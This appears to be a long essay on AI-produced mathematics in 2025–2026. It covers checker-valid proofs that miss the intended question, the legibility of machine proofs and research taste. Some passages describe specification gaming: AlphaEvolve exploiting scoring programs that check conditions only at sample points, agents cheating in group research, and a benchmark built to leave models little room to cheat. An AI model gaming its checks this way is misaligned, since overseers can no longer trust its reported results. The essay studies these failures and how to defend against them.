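Researchers could already test this on AI models. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring the qualities that nobody rewards. They expect those qualities to deteriorate, but report no results. Researchers could also train a model on a proof checker's reward alone and save versions of it along the way. Mathematicians would study a proof without knowing which version wrote it, then try to use its ideas on a new problem. If they did better with proofs from later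 versions, training for correctness would also be improving understanding, and if they did worse, it would be reducing understanding.

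## Can a result pass the check and still miss the question?

A checker tests only the written statement, so a model can prove exactly what somebody wrote without answering what they wanted to know. When that happens, even someone who cares only about answers, and not about understanding, doesn't get the answer they wanted.

### An Erdős problem with an easy reading

In late November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system built by the start-up Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem was nearly 30 years old but had a very short solution.

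Choose some different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. Now list all their powers in order, including a 1 for each number:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Erdős asked whether every large enough whole number is a sum of terms from such a list, using each term at most once.

An old result called Brown's criterion gives the answer. If a list starts with 1, and no term is larger than 1 plus the sum of the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once. Let x be any term. For each chosen number d, the powers of d that come before x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these bounds over all the chosen numbers gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

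Aristotle's proof works only if 1 is allowed as a power. It doesn't cover a harder version that Erdős and three colleagues posed in 1996, in which the powers must start at d or higher and the chosen numbers have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7 without the 1s, the same calculation guarantees only x − 4, so the argument fails.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct. He suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it in two problem collections in 1997, though he called this "pure speculation". Terence Tao was more definite, saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", as quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

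The Lean statement came from a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on that collection, the statement originally contained an extra assumption by mistake, but Aristotle didn't use it, so the mistranslation didn't affect the result. If there was an error, it was in what Erdős wrote in 1997, and comparing the Lean file with his wording wouldn't have revealed it.

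### What happened when Gemini tried 700 problems

A larger study suggests that such cases were common among the early AI solutions. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe how, over a week in December 2025, they ran an AI agent called Aletheia on every problem that Bloom's website still marked as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language and includes an AI verifier meant to filter out bad ones. Mathematicians then graded the remaining proofs.

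| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

The other 50 technically correct answers, almost four in five, were valid proofs of something Erdős hadn't meant, and often of something trivial.

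Most of these misreadings came from ambiguous terms. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two ways of combining sequences, and Aletheia sometimes used the wrong one. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. In other cases the website had miscopied a problem, or Erdős himself had misstated it.

Problem 75 is an example of a slip by Erdős himself. It asks for an infinite graph that needs ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity) if points joined by a line must have different colours. The graph must also satisfy a condition on its finite parts. In a 1995 paper, Erdős forgot to say that the graph should have only ℵ₁ points. Aletheia built a much bigger graph, which answered the question as printed and required some real mathematics. Feng and colleagues learned of the omission only when they consulted outside experts.

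Only four of the 13 meaningful answers were new, and two of those solved just part of a problem. For the other nine, the literature already contained a solution, which Aletheia had either found or rediscovered. Feng and colleagues thought none of the four new answers deserved its own research paper. Their slowest work was searching the literature and working out whether an answer addressed the intended question, and they point out that formal verification can't help with either.

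Errors in a problem statement often make the problem easier, so a weak solver's successes will be concentrated among the faulty problems. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 statements contain an error that makes them easy. A system that solves 90% of these and 1% of the sound ones will have about 37 successes, of which 27 miss the question. A system that solves the same 27 faulty problems and half of the sound ones will have 512 successes, of which only about 5% miss the question. This proportion should therefore fall as AI systems improve, even if nobody corrects the statements, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI misses the point four times out of five.

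### Searches that exploit a loose score

Some AI systems search for an object with the highest possible score, rather than for a proof that either succeeds or fails. They can try thousands of variations, which gives them many chances to find a weakness in the scoring.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used such a system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems. A language model writes programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a dense packing of shapes. A scoring program rates the best object each search program finds, and the language model modifies the more successful search programs to produce the next generation.

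The researchers, who included Tao, observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. One cause was a scoring program that checked a condition only at selected points, although the condition was supposed to hold everywhere. Another was unreliable output from cheap language models used in the setup.

Suppose a function must never be negative, and the scoring program checks it at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all of these points, so it passes, but it drops to −1 halfway between them. Checking ten times as many points would rule out this function, but cos(200πx) would still pass.

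A sounder repair is to limit how steep the function can be. If its slope stays between −L and L and the tested points are a distance h apart, the scoring program can require a value of at least Lh/2 at each one. Every x is within h/2 of a tested point, so the function can't fall below zero.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes drifted towards stable but trivial solutions, and that they needed cleverer scoring programs to prevent this. For some problems they replaced a count with a continuous score. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touch gives no credit for a near miss, so they used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. A continuous score wouldn't by itself close a loophole in the scoring, however.

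The researchers also checked results in more than one way. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, they wanted a construction that works for infinitely many prime numbers. They scored each candidate on many large primes, so a trick that worked for only a few would score badly. They then asked another AI system, Deep Think, to derive a formula for the size of the set and prove it, and compared the formula with the sizes they had computed. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof to translate, so the researchers checked them by hand.

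Specification gaming also occurs when AI agents do machine-learning research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of such agents, cites a case study of cheating in agent groups.

### The elliptic-curve record

A result can miss the question even when nobody has misread or exploited anything. The recent record for elliptic curves is a hard case of this kind.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Number theorists want to know which solutions are rational, meaning x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. One rational solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another rational solution. Drawing more lines in this way gives all the other rational solutions.

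The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all its rational solutions, apart from a finite number of exceptions. This curve needs only one starting point, so its rank is 1. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that most experts used to think any rank was possible, but recent evidence suggests otherwise.

At the start of 2026, the record was a curve with rank at least 29. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that the last improvement had taken people 18 years, and that Anthropic's Claude has now found curves of rank 30 and 31. Bischoff writes in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude needed only days. Quanta Magazine reported in November that the record had reached at least 32, through searches based on a technique that the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered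 in 2006.

The record is real, and anyone can verify it by substituting the 32 points into the equation and computing a number to confirm that they are independent. Someone who wanted only a curve of rank 32 would have what they asked for.

But the record hardly helps settle whether ranks are bounded. It rules out any limit below 32, but the limit could be 32 or 500, or there could be no limit. No list of records could prove that ranks are unbounded, because that would take an argument covering infinitely many ranks. A proof that there is a limit would have to cover every elliptic curve.

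The human record of 29 left the question open in the same way, so AI didn't create this gap. The highest known rank is a proxy for progress on the theory of ranks, and it was a better proxy when raising it took years of thought about how to construct high-rank curves. The new curves may still be useful if number theorists can learn something from how they arise.

The Jacobian conjecture is usually stated for all dimensions, so the three-dimensional counterexample of 2026 settles it. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) observes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still wide open.

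The official wording of the Navier–Stokes problem offers four alternatives, and proving any one of them is enough. OpenAI proved the two that allow the solver to choose an outside force acting on the fluid. Its Lean statement was essentially the one already in DeepMind's collection, so OpenAI hadn't made the question easier for itself. Still, Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The proof doesn't settle whether a smooth flow can break down without an outside force. OpenAI therefore answered the question as officially set, but perhaps not the one many mathematicians had in mind.

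### What better statements and checks can fix

Someone optimistic about verifiable results can reply that most of these failures are ordinary mistakes, which people can find and correct. There is good evidence for this.

DeepMind's collection now has 7,559 statements, and its contributors have fixed 291 that didn't match their intended meaning. At least 83% of these errors arose in the translation into Lean. Every new statement needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Contributors also prove small test theorems about their definitions. For example, if a definition of "prime" accidentally included 1, trying to prove that 1 is not prime would expose the mistake.

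AI systems also help with the auditing. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, and when a prover settles an open problem, they check whether its statement was faulty. A solution that is easy only because of a faulty statement is useful here, because it shows people what to correct.

Attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 improved the question. The original asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many values f(n) are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. When k is 3, only the values 1 and −1 qualify, because every other integer is divisible by a prime. A cubic polynomial takes each of those values at most three times, so the answer is trivially no. The revised problem requires k to be greater than 3 and rules out other easy cases.

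An audit of 100 statements from the collection found that 14 were still unfaithful to the original. Of these, seven were valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three made the problem weaker, the kind of error that could give an AI system undeserved credit. But the sample contained no open problems, where errors are probably harder to spot because nobody has worked through a proof.

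*FrontierMath Erdős* shows how much careful design can help. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, and reviewed the Lean statements that the team had to write from scratch. The checking program accepts a proof only if its statement and all the definitions behind it match the trusted versions exactly. It rejects unapproved axioms and rechecks the whole proof outside the model's reach. The team still has to trust Lean's core and the checking program, but a model has little room to cheat. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled five of the conjectures over repeated attempts. Bloom had judged in advance that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This is a great improvement on the 50 empty answers from the Gemini study.

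These precautions can't remove every gap, because some questions never had one definite meaning. Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical definitions. An AI agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. Bloom had to choose one version of each of several such problems for the benchmark, and tried to capture their "spirit". Erdős is no longer alive to clarify what he meant, and another mathematician might have chosen different versions.

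Correcting the wording wouldn't help in the elliptic-curve case. One could instead ask a system whether ranks are bounded, which is the question people care about, but it would then get no credit until it had a complete proof. A search can work towards a higher record, so records are an attractive target even to people who know that they aren't the real question.

Strict checking can also reject answers that mathematicians would value. Suppose a model showed that one of the 68 conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Mathematicians would often accept this as the definitive answer to the first conjecture for the time being, but the benchmark would count it as a failure.

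## Do machine-made results bring understanding?

A proof can be correct, answer the question its readers had in mind, and still leave them unsure why the result is true. The medallists fear that AI will make this normal. Once people agree on what to look for, they can check whether a particular proof has left its readers unsure in this way.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, proposes that understanding a piece of mathematics means having certain abilities. Someone who has to explain what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. For a proof, four abilities are fairly easy to test. Someone who understands it can:

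- explain why the result holds, beyond confirming each step
- adapt the argument to a related problem
- predict where the argument would fail
- teach it to someone with the usual background.

Avigad gives an example that goes back to Diophantus. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 8² + 1². This always happens, and school algebra proves it:

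(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check the formula by multiplying out, but that doesn't seem to explain where it comes from. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is a square root of −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b². The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares.

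A reader who understands the second proof can do more than one who has checked the first. Replacing i with √−2 turns the norm into a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of that form must also have that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2×1² and 11 = 3² + 2×1², and their product is 33 = 5² + 2×2². The reader also has a reason to doubt that the pattern extends to sums of three squares, because the proof would need a number system with a suitable norm. The pattern does fail there, since 3 and 5 are sums of three squares (one of them zero) but 15 is not.

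Avigad also quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, as well as that each step is correct. Avigad's definition covers machines as well as people, so an AI system could in principle understand a proof that no person does, but the dispute in mathematics is about what people understand.

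### What correctness leaves out

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue that formal correctness is secondary to what proofs are for. A correct proof may establish something trivial or unconnected to the rest of mathematics. They also argue that a proof can be valuable without being correct.

The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. He thought it would doom mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while they search for proofs. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher, suggests that a proof should let readers reach the conclusion for themselves without having to trust the author. A Lean file partly meets this standard, because readers can run the checker instead of trusting the author, but most will be trusting the program rather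 than following the reasoning.

The history of the four-colour theorem supports both of Weatherall and Wolfson's claims. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and 11 years passed before Percy Heawood found a gap in it. Mathematicians still learned a great deal from the incorrect proof. Heawood used Kempe's ideas to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later built on them.

The outline of Appel and Haken's correct proof is simple. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that any map containing one of these arrangements needs only four colours if all smaller maps do. The smallest map needing five colours therefore can't exist, so four colours are enough for every map.

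Four mathematicians shortened the list of arrangements in the proof of the four colour theorem to 633 in 1997, and Georges Gonthier checked the whole proof with a proof assistant in 2005. This removed any doubt about the theorem, but mathematicians' original complaint still applies, because the explanation of why four colours are enough depends on checking a long list of cases.

Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that proof is valuable for what mathematicians do to produce it, including choosing definitions and developing techniques, and not for the finished text. This goes too far, since students learn a great deal from proofs that other people found. Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, takes a milder position in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He thinks that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value even if the proof is ugly. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered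 him for years and he still didn't see why the answer was true, he would not consider the work "done".

### The unit-distance construction

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is the AI result that experts have examined most thoroughly. Erdős's construction uses a square grid, which can be treated as a set of Gaussian integers. Two grid points are √65 apart if the horizontal and vertical gaps between them are 8 and 1, or 7 and 4, in either order. Counting every direction, a point in the middle of the grid has 16 neighbours at that distance, but only 8 at distance √5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns the √65 distances into unit distances. Replacing 65 with a number that has more prime factors of the right kind gives more neighbours but requires a bigger grid, so the gain is slight.

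OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and used number systems of increasing degree, which behave like grids in increasingly many dimensions. It then projected the points onto the plane. With f complex dimensions, there are at most about aᶠ points and at least about bᶠ unit distances, where a and b are fixed and b is larger than a. If a were 10 and b were 11, the number of unit distances would be at least about the number of points to the power 1.04 (log 11 / log 10). This exponent stays the same as f grows, whereas Erdős's exponent falls towards 1.

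The model's proof was readable after some editing with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Alon and colleagues then produced a version a few pages long for readers who have taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. Will Sawin, one of the group, noticed while reading the proof that the primes could all come from a single ordinary prime number, such as 101, instead of the many the model had used. In retrospect, the group calls the original argument "unnecessarily subtle".

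Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when he considered whether the result had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. The result showed that number theory is much more useful for such geometric questions than people had suspected. But it brought no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts could have found a counterexample a month earlier if someone had assembled them to look for one. If she is right, the model's main contribution was to show that the search was worthwhile.

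Sawin's comments are good evidence of understanding. He explained that a mathematician might have given up on the idea because the natural calculation in any one number system of this kind gives Erdős's bound again, with no sign that changing the system would help. He also predicted that the method would be hard to extend to a related problem, which asks how few different distances n points can determine. In the unit-distance problem, each suitable prime doubles the number of useful points, whereas in the related problem a prime of size N improves the count only by a factor of 1 + 1/N, a gain of about 1% when N is 101.

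In July, Tao went further in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. He placed Erdős's and OpenAI's constructions at two ends of a range. Erdős fixed the degree of the number system and added primes, while OpenAI's model fixed the primes and raised the degree. A construction found with Anthropic's Mythos lies between them, with both the degree and the number of primes growing. It gives a weaker result but needs less number theory. Tao could easily imagine a history in which people or machines discovered this intermediate construction first and then improved it. The mathematician Cosmin Pohoata has proposed the names "horizontal amplification" for adding primes and "vertical amplification" for raising the degree.

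Mathematicians therefore came to understand this result within weeks, but it may have been unusually easy to understand. Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. For unit distances, the hints might begin with "Look for a counterexample" and later suggest number systems of increasing degree. He guesses that these hints would be fairly short, and that experts would have needed many more to find the 2010s proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz that nearly settled the distinct-distances problem. In August he remarked that the most notable results from language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples, according to *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions. The fact that mathematicians quickly understood a short counterexample is weak evidence about how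 well they would understand long proofs.

### An idea that people reused

By the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues had adapted the idea of raising the degree to another famous problem of Erdős (*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, 2026). The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives only 7 different sums of two members but 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 7 products but 10 sums. Erdős conjectured that any large set of n numbers has close to n² different sums or close to n² different products.

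Bloom and colleagues started with a known construction that multiplies every member of a set G by every member of a set P. Products of members of G often coincide, and so do sums of members of P. With whole numbers, this barely helps because the members of G spread out too quickly. In a number system of degree d, both sets become boxes in a space of about d dimensions, and each dimension further reduces the number of distinct products. That number falls below n² by a factor of at least 2ᵈ.

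Since n also grows exponentially with d, this is a substantial saving. If n were 1,024ᵈ, for example, a factor of 2ᵈ would equal n^(1/10), a fixed power of n, which is what a counterexample requires. Bloom and colleagues obtain an exponent of at least 0.00000087, which is tiny but large enough for a counterexample.

They say that the AI disproof inspired them to try number systems of high degree, but that people came up with almost everything else. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma. The new proof needs much less number theory than the unit-distance construction. In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, Bloom (2026) then tried to give readers some intuition for where both constructions came from and why they work.

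Here people adapted the idea behind an AI proof, simplified it, taught it to others and studied its limits. Bloom and colleagues point out that the sum-product conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, because their construction needs number fields of ever-higher degree. In October, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) confirmed that similar constructions within a single fixed number field do not disprove it.

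*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) studies how far n points in a square, each with a line through it, can stay from one another's lines. The author hoped to use number systems of high degree to achieve a distance of about n^(−4/5). GPT-5.6 Pro suggested a different lattice, which raised the distance to about n^(−2/3), the best possible exponent. For a million points, ignoring constant factors, that is an increase from 0.000016 to 0.0001. The author could say exactly which idea came from the model and what it replaced, as one would with a colleague's suggestion.

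### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is far longer, at about 165 pages. It proves that for any positive viscosity, a smooth outside force can make a fluid that starts at rest reach unbounded speed in a finite time, while its total energy stays bounded.

The paper opens with a four-page physical description and an 18-page outline meant to explain the work. Any smooth flow satisfies the equations if one defines the outside force as whatever is left over. The difficulty is finding a flow whose speed becomes unbounded while the leftover force stays smooth.

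The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. Let τ be the time remaining before it breaks down, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height like τ^(1/2 − h), and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Its energy is roughly the volume times the square of the speed:

τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

When τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes a tenth as wide and slightly more than ten times as fast, but has about a tenth of the energy.

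Joining this core to the calmer fluid outside it leaves an imbalance in the ring between them. An outside force could correct the imbalance only by becoming infinite, so the proof instead adds two families of small oscillating pulses. These draw energy from the surrounding flow and carry enough momentum to cancel the worst of the imbalance. Further corrections deal with what remains.

Part of the strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows by combining infinitely many smooth layers. Quanta Magazine reports that both OpenAI and the rival team of Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on this work. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, was "thrilled" by the solution but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. They had also seen the potential of the outside force, a term that Scientific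 American says most experts usually left out of the equations.

Five days before the announcement, Tao used Navier–Stokes as an example of how an AI solution could damage a field. According to the summary in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he imagined a company running the whole search in private, so that the problem was technically solved but mathematics gained almost nothing. Some of this happened. OpenAI reports that its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, far more than anyone could read, so people can learn little from the failed attempts.

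But other mathematicians have learned from the proof. Lei and Ren wrote a two-part exposition of it, then published their own version, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), on 27 November, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement. They name two ideas that they keep from the original, one of which is the use of two pulse families. They choose a different outer flow, which makes three stages of the construction unnecessary, and replace an infinite series of corrections to the background flow with a finite procedure. They also show that the outside force can be as weak as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start.

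Nobody could make these changes without understanding the argument in detail. But the simplified proof still takes more than 115 pages, so few people are likely to read all of it. It is also not yet clear whether the pulses will be useful for other equations. Lei and Ren mention that Alpöge and Buckmaster have since announced a breakdown with no outside force, using a different kind of flow. Understanding has followed this solution, as Nguyen would expect, but the clearest evidence so far comes from two specialists.

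### The Euler proof and the pressure to publish

Buckmaster and Alpöge's own result from August is less encouraging. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can also break down under an outside force. By 22 August they had a proof that Lean accepted, but Buckmaster called the first version a language model produced "the most horrendous I have ever read".

The pair had planned to write something more elegant when word of their progress reached OpenAI and they decided to publish early. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". Both wanted readers to understand the proof and had the expertise to explain it, but the race left them too little time. Before machine checking, they would have had to make such a proof readable before anyone could be confident that it was correct. Because Lean could check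 the proof, they no longer had that practical reason to wait.

### Reading machine-written Lean proofs

Proofs written in Lean raise a separate difficulty. In *Proofs and the tools they use*, a talk to mathematicians in April 2025, Macbeth (2025) compared AI-generated Lean proofs from recent papers with versions cleaned up by hand. Macbeth began with the mathematician Alex Kontorovich's hope that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, and his nightmare that it would do so in a million lines of incomprehensible code.

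The examples were much smaller, mostly from school competitions. Much of the AI-written code was irrelevant. The models often underused Lean's automatic tools, writing out work that a single command would have covered. Macbeth's versions used a few steps, each a call to a standard algorithm. People find this style hard to write but easy to read.

One of these problems, from 1987, concerns whole numbers x and y that satisfy y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. In Macbeth's cleaned-up proof, the equation implies that y² is at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and the computer then tries every case. This is short and clear, but it doesn't give much insight into the equation. One can also rewrite the equation as

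(3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507 = 3 × 13 × 13

Since 3x² + 1 is positive and never a multiple of 3, it must be 1, 13 or 169. Only 13 works, and it gives x² = 4 and y² = 49. Finding this version takes an idea that a student can try on other equations. Cleaning up a proof can therefore make it readable without making it explain why the result is true.

Macbeth picked the examples mainly to criticise them, and AI systems have improved enormously since then, so the talk can't show how common such proofs are now. It does suggest a cause: the developers had trained these systems only to produce proofs, without rewarding short or good ones. Whether training could reward proofs that people understand is an open question.

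Proofs in ordinary language had similar faults early in 2026. In February, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions, and Litt estimated that AI systems had solved between six and eight of them. Bessis quotes Litt complaining that many of the correct solutions were so badly written that they were extremely hard to check. Litt could usually identify the main ideas and obstacles in the human solutions. The models "usually just plow ahead", while the human solvers often invented useful objects or terms along the way.

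### Asking the model to explain

A defender of machine proofs can reply that nobody has to read the first draft, because the model can rewrite and explain it. Such explanations already help. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that its author used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro to understand the proofs an AI agent had generated, then verified the proofs independently. Tao used AI tools to get initial summaries of the unit-distance arguments and to learn some of the number theory. Both then did more work themselves, as one would hope a student with a tutor would.

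Idrissi, who uses language models a lot, is much less impressed by their mathematical writing. In his experience, they may spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the main point only in passing. He also finds that they can surround one mistake with so much sensible mathematics that finding it takes expertise. Lean doesn't solve this problem, since it checks only the formal proof. A model could still give a correct proof with a wrong English explanation of why it works.

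This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it. Readers can test an explanation by using it, as one can test the Gaussian-integer proof by replacing i with √−2. If the explanation is wrong, the new argument will probably fail. But somebody has to try it. Nine distinguished mathematicians studied the unit-distance proof, and most of the papers in OpenAI's October release are unlikely to get that much attention unless institutions pay for it or companies accept a duty to explain what they publish.

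### What later work uses

One can already roughly count how often later work uses the method from the AI's unit-distance proof and how often it uses only the theorem.

Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) used computer searches to raise it further, and Tao put the record at about 1.0358 in July. The AI disproof also drew attention to the subject, which led Senger to release *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), an unfinished argument dating mostly from 2015 to 2021.

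| Later work | What it takes from the AI proof |
|---|---|
| Sawin | The method, made explicit and improved |
| *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* | The method, tuned to raise the record |
| Bloom and colleagues | The idea of raising the degree, for a new problem |
| *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* | Number systems of high degree, for another problem |
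| Tao, in What's new | The main ideas, simplified and compared with others |
| Senger | No method, only renewed interest |

None of these works uses only the theorem. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because the result is a counterexample. Knowing that Erdős's conjecture is false gives researchers little to build on, so later work almost has to use the construction. With a positive theorem, others can cite the statement and ignore the proof. The table also covers a famous result that received expert attention at once.

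A fairer count would use a random sample of AI proofs, including obscure ones, each matched with a human proof of similar kind and importance, and judges who didn't know which proofs came from machines. The medallists' fear about lost insight would look exaggerated if the methods in the AI proofs spread about as often as those in the human proofs, and justified if people mostly cited the AI theorems without using their methods.

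Machines will make it harder to interpret a count of how often later papers reuse an idea. When GPT-5.6 Pro improves an argument, the reuse of an idea may show what the model can do rather than what its user understands. Researchers could separate the two by asking people who reuse an idea to explain it at a blackboard, without a model, and to say which changes to the problem would make it fail.

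## Can AI systems choose problems well?

People chose most of the problems that AI systems solved in 2026. For its August release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company says it spent less than $2,000 on each, though Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many other problems it spent the same amount on without success.

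Each open problem that mathematicians hand down is one that somebody thought worth posing and others kept coming back to. An AI system that solves one benefits from their judgement without having to use its own. Once AI has worked through the best-known lists of problems, somebody will have to decide what to ask next. That takes research taste, which is judgement about which problems, concepts and directions are worth pursuing.

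### What makes a problem good

In a 1900 lecture in Paris, David Hilbert set out problems for the new century. He said a good problem should be clear and easy to grasp, and hard enough to be attractive without being hopeless. He also judged problems by what came of them. Ernst Kummer's work on Fermat's Last Theorem produced ideal numbers, which became basic to number theory, even though the theorem itself looks like an isolated curiosity.

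Henri Poincaré thought the facts most worth studying were those that reveal connections between long-known facts thought to be unrelated. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture does well by this standard, since it connects plane geometry with number theory.

G. H. Hardy gave an example of a fact that is true, surprising and unimportant. Leaving aside trivial cases, 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). A computer can confirm this instantly, but the fact leads to no further mathematics. Hardy contrasted such curiosities with what he called serious theorems, which connect significant ideas and have generality and depth. His examples included Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

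John von Neumann warned in 1947 that a branch of mathematics can develop so far from its origins in the empirical sciences that it becomes a mass of insignificant details. He thought people with exceptionally good taste could prevent this.

These criteria sometimes conflict. For example, a researcher may have to choose between a deep problem that takes a year to explain and a shallow one that anyone can grasp. Taste includes deciding which criterion matters more in a particular case.

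### Why a program can't easily check taste

A proof checker returns a result within minutes or hours, but the value of a problem may take decades to become clear. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, observes that gains in productivity are immediately obvious while real progress is clear only in retrospect, so people optimise the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because a company can't wait 20 years for each reward. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

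How fruitful a problem becomes also depends on whether other people work on it. Students stopped working on foliation theory while it still had good questions. Conversely, an eminent mathematician who recommends a problem may make it fruitful by attracting talented people to it, as Hilbert did. It is then hard to tell how much of the success came from good judgement and how much from influence.

Some disagreements about taste are disagreements about values. Gowers's problem-solvers and theory-builders could agree on every fact about a problem and still disagree about whether to spend five years on it. Some AI researchers have therefore tried to learn individual researchers' taste, as in *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026). Most experiments instead use a proxy for a whole community's judgement.

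### Training a model on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. If cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that a paper p receives in year t, its impact is the sum of the expected values:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Researchers collected 2.1 million papers and formed 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations than the other. A language model read both titles and abstracts and predicted which paper had more citations. The researchers rewarded the model for correct predictions, just as companies reward models for correct proofs.

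In the tests, the model saw each pair twice, with the order reversed, and had to be right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. The larger of the two main models improved on every test:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, all fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, mathematics only | 79.9% | 89.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
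| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

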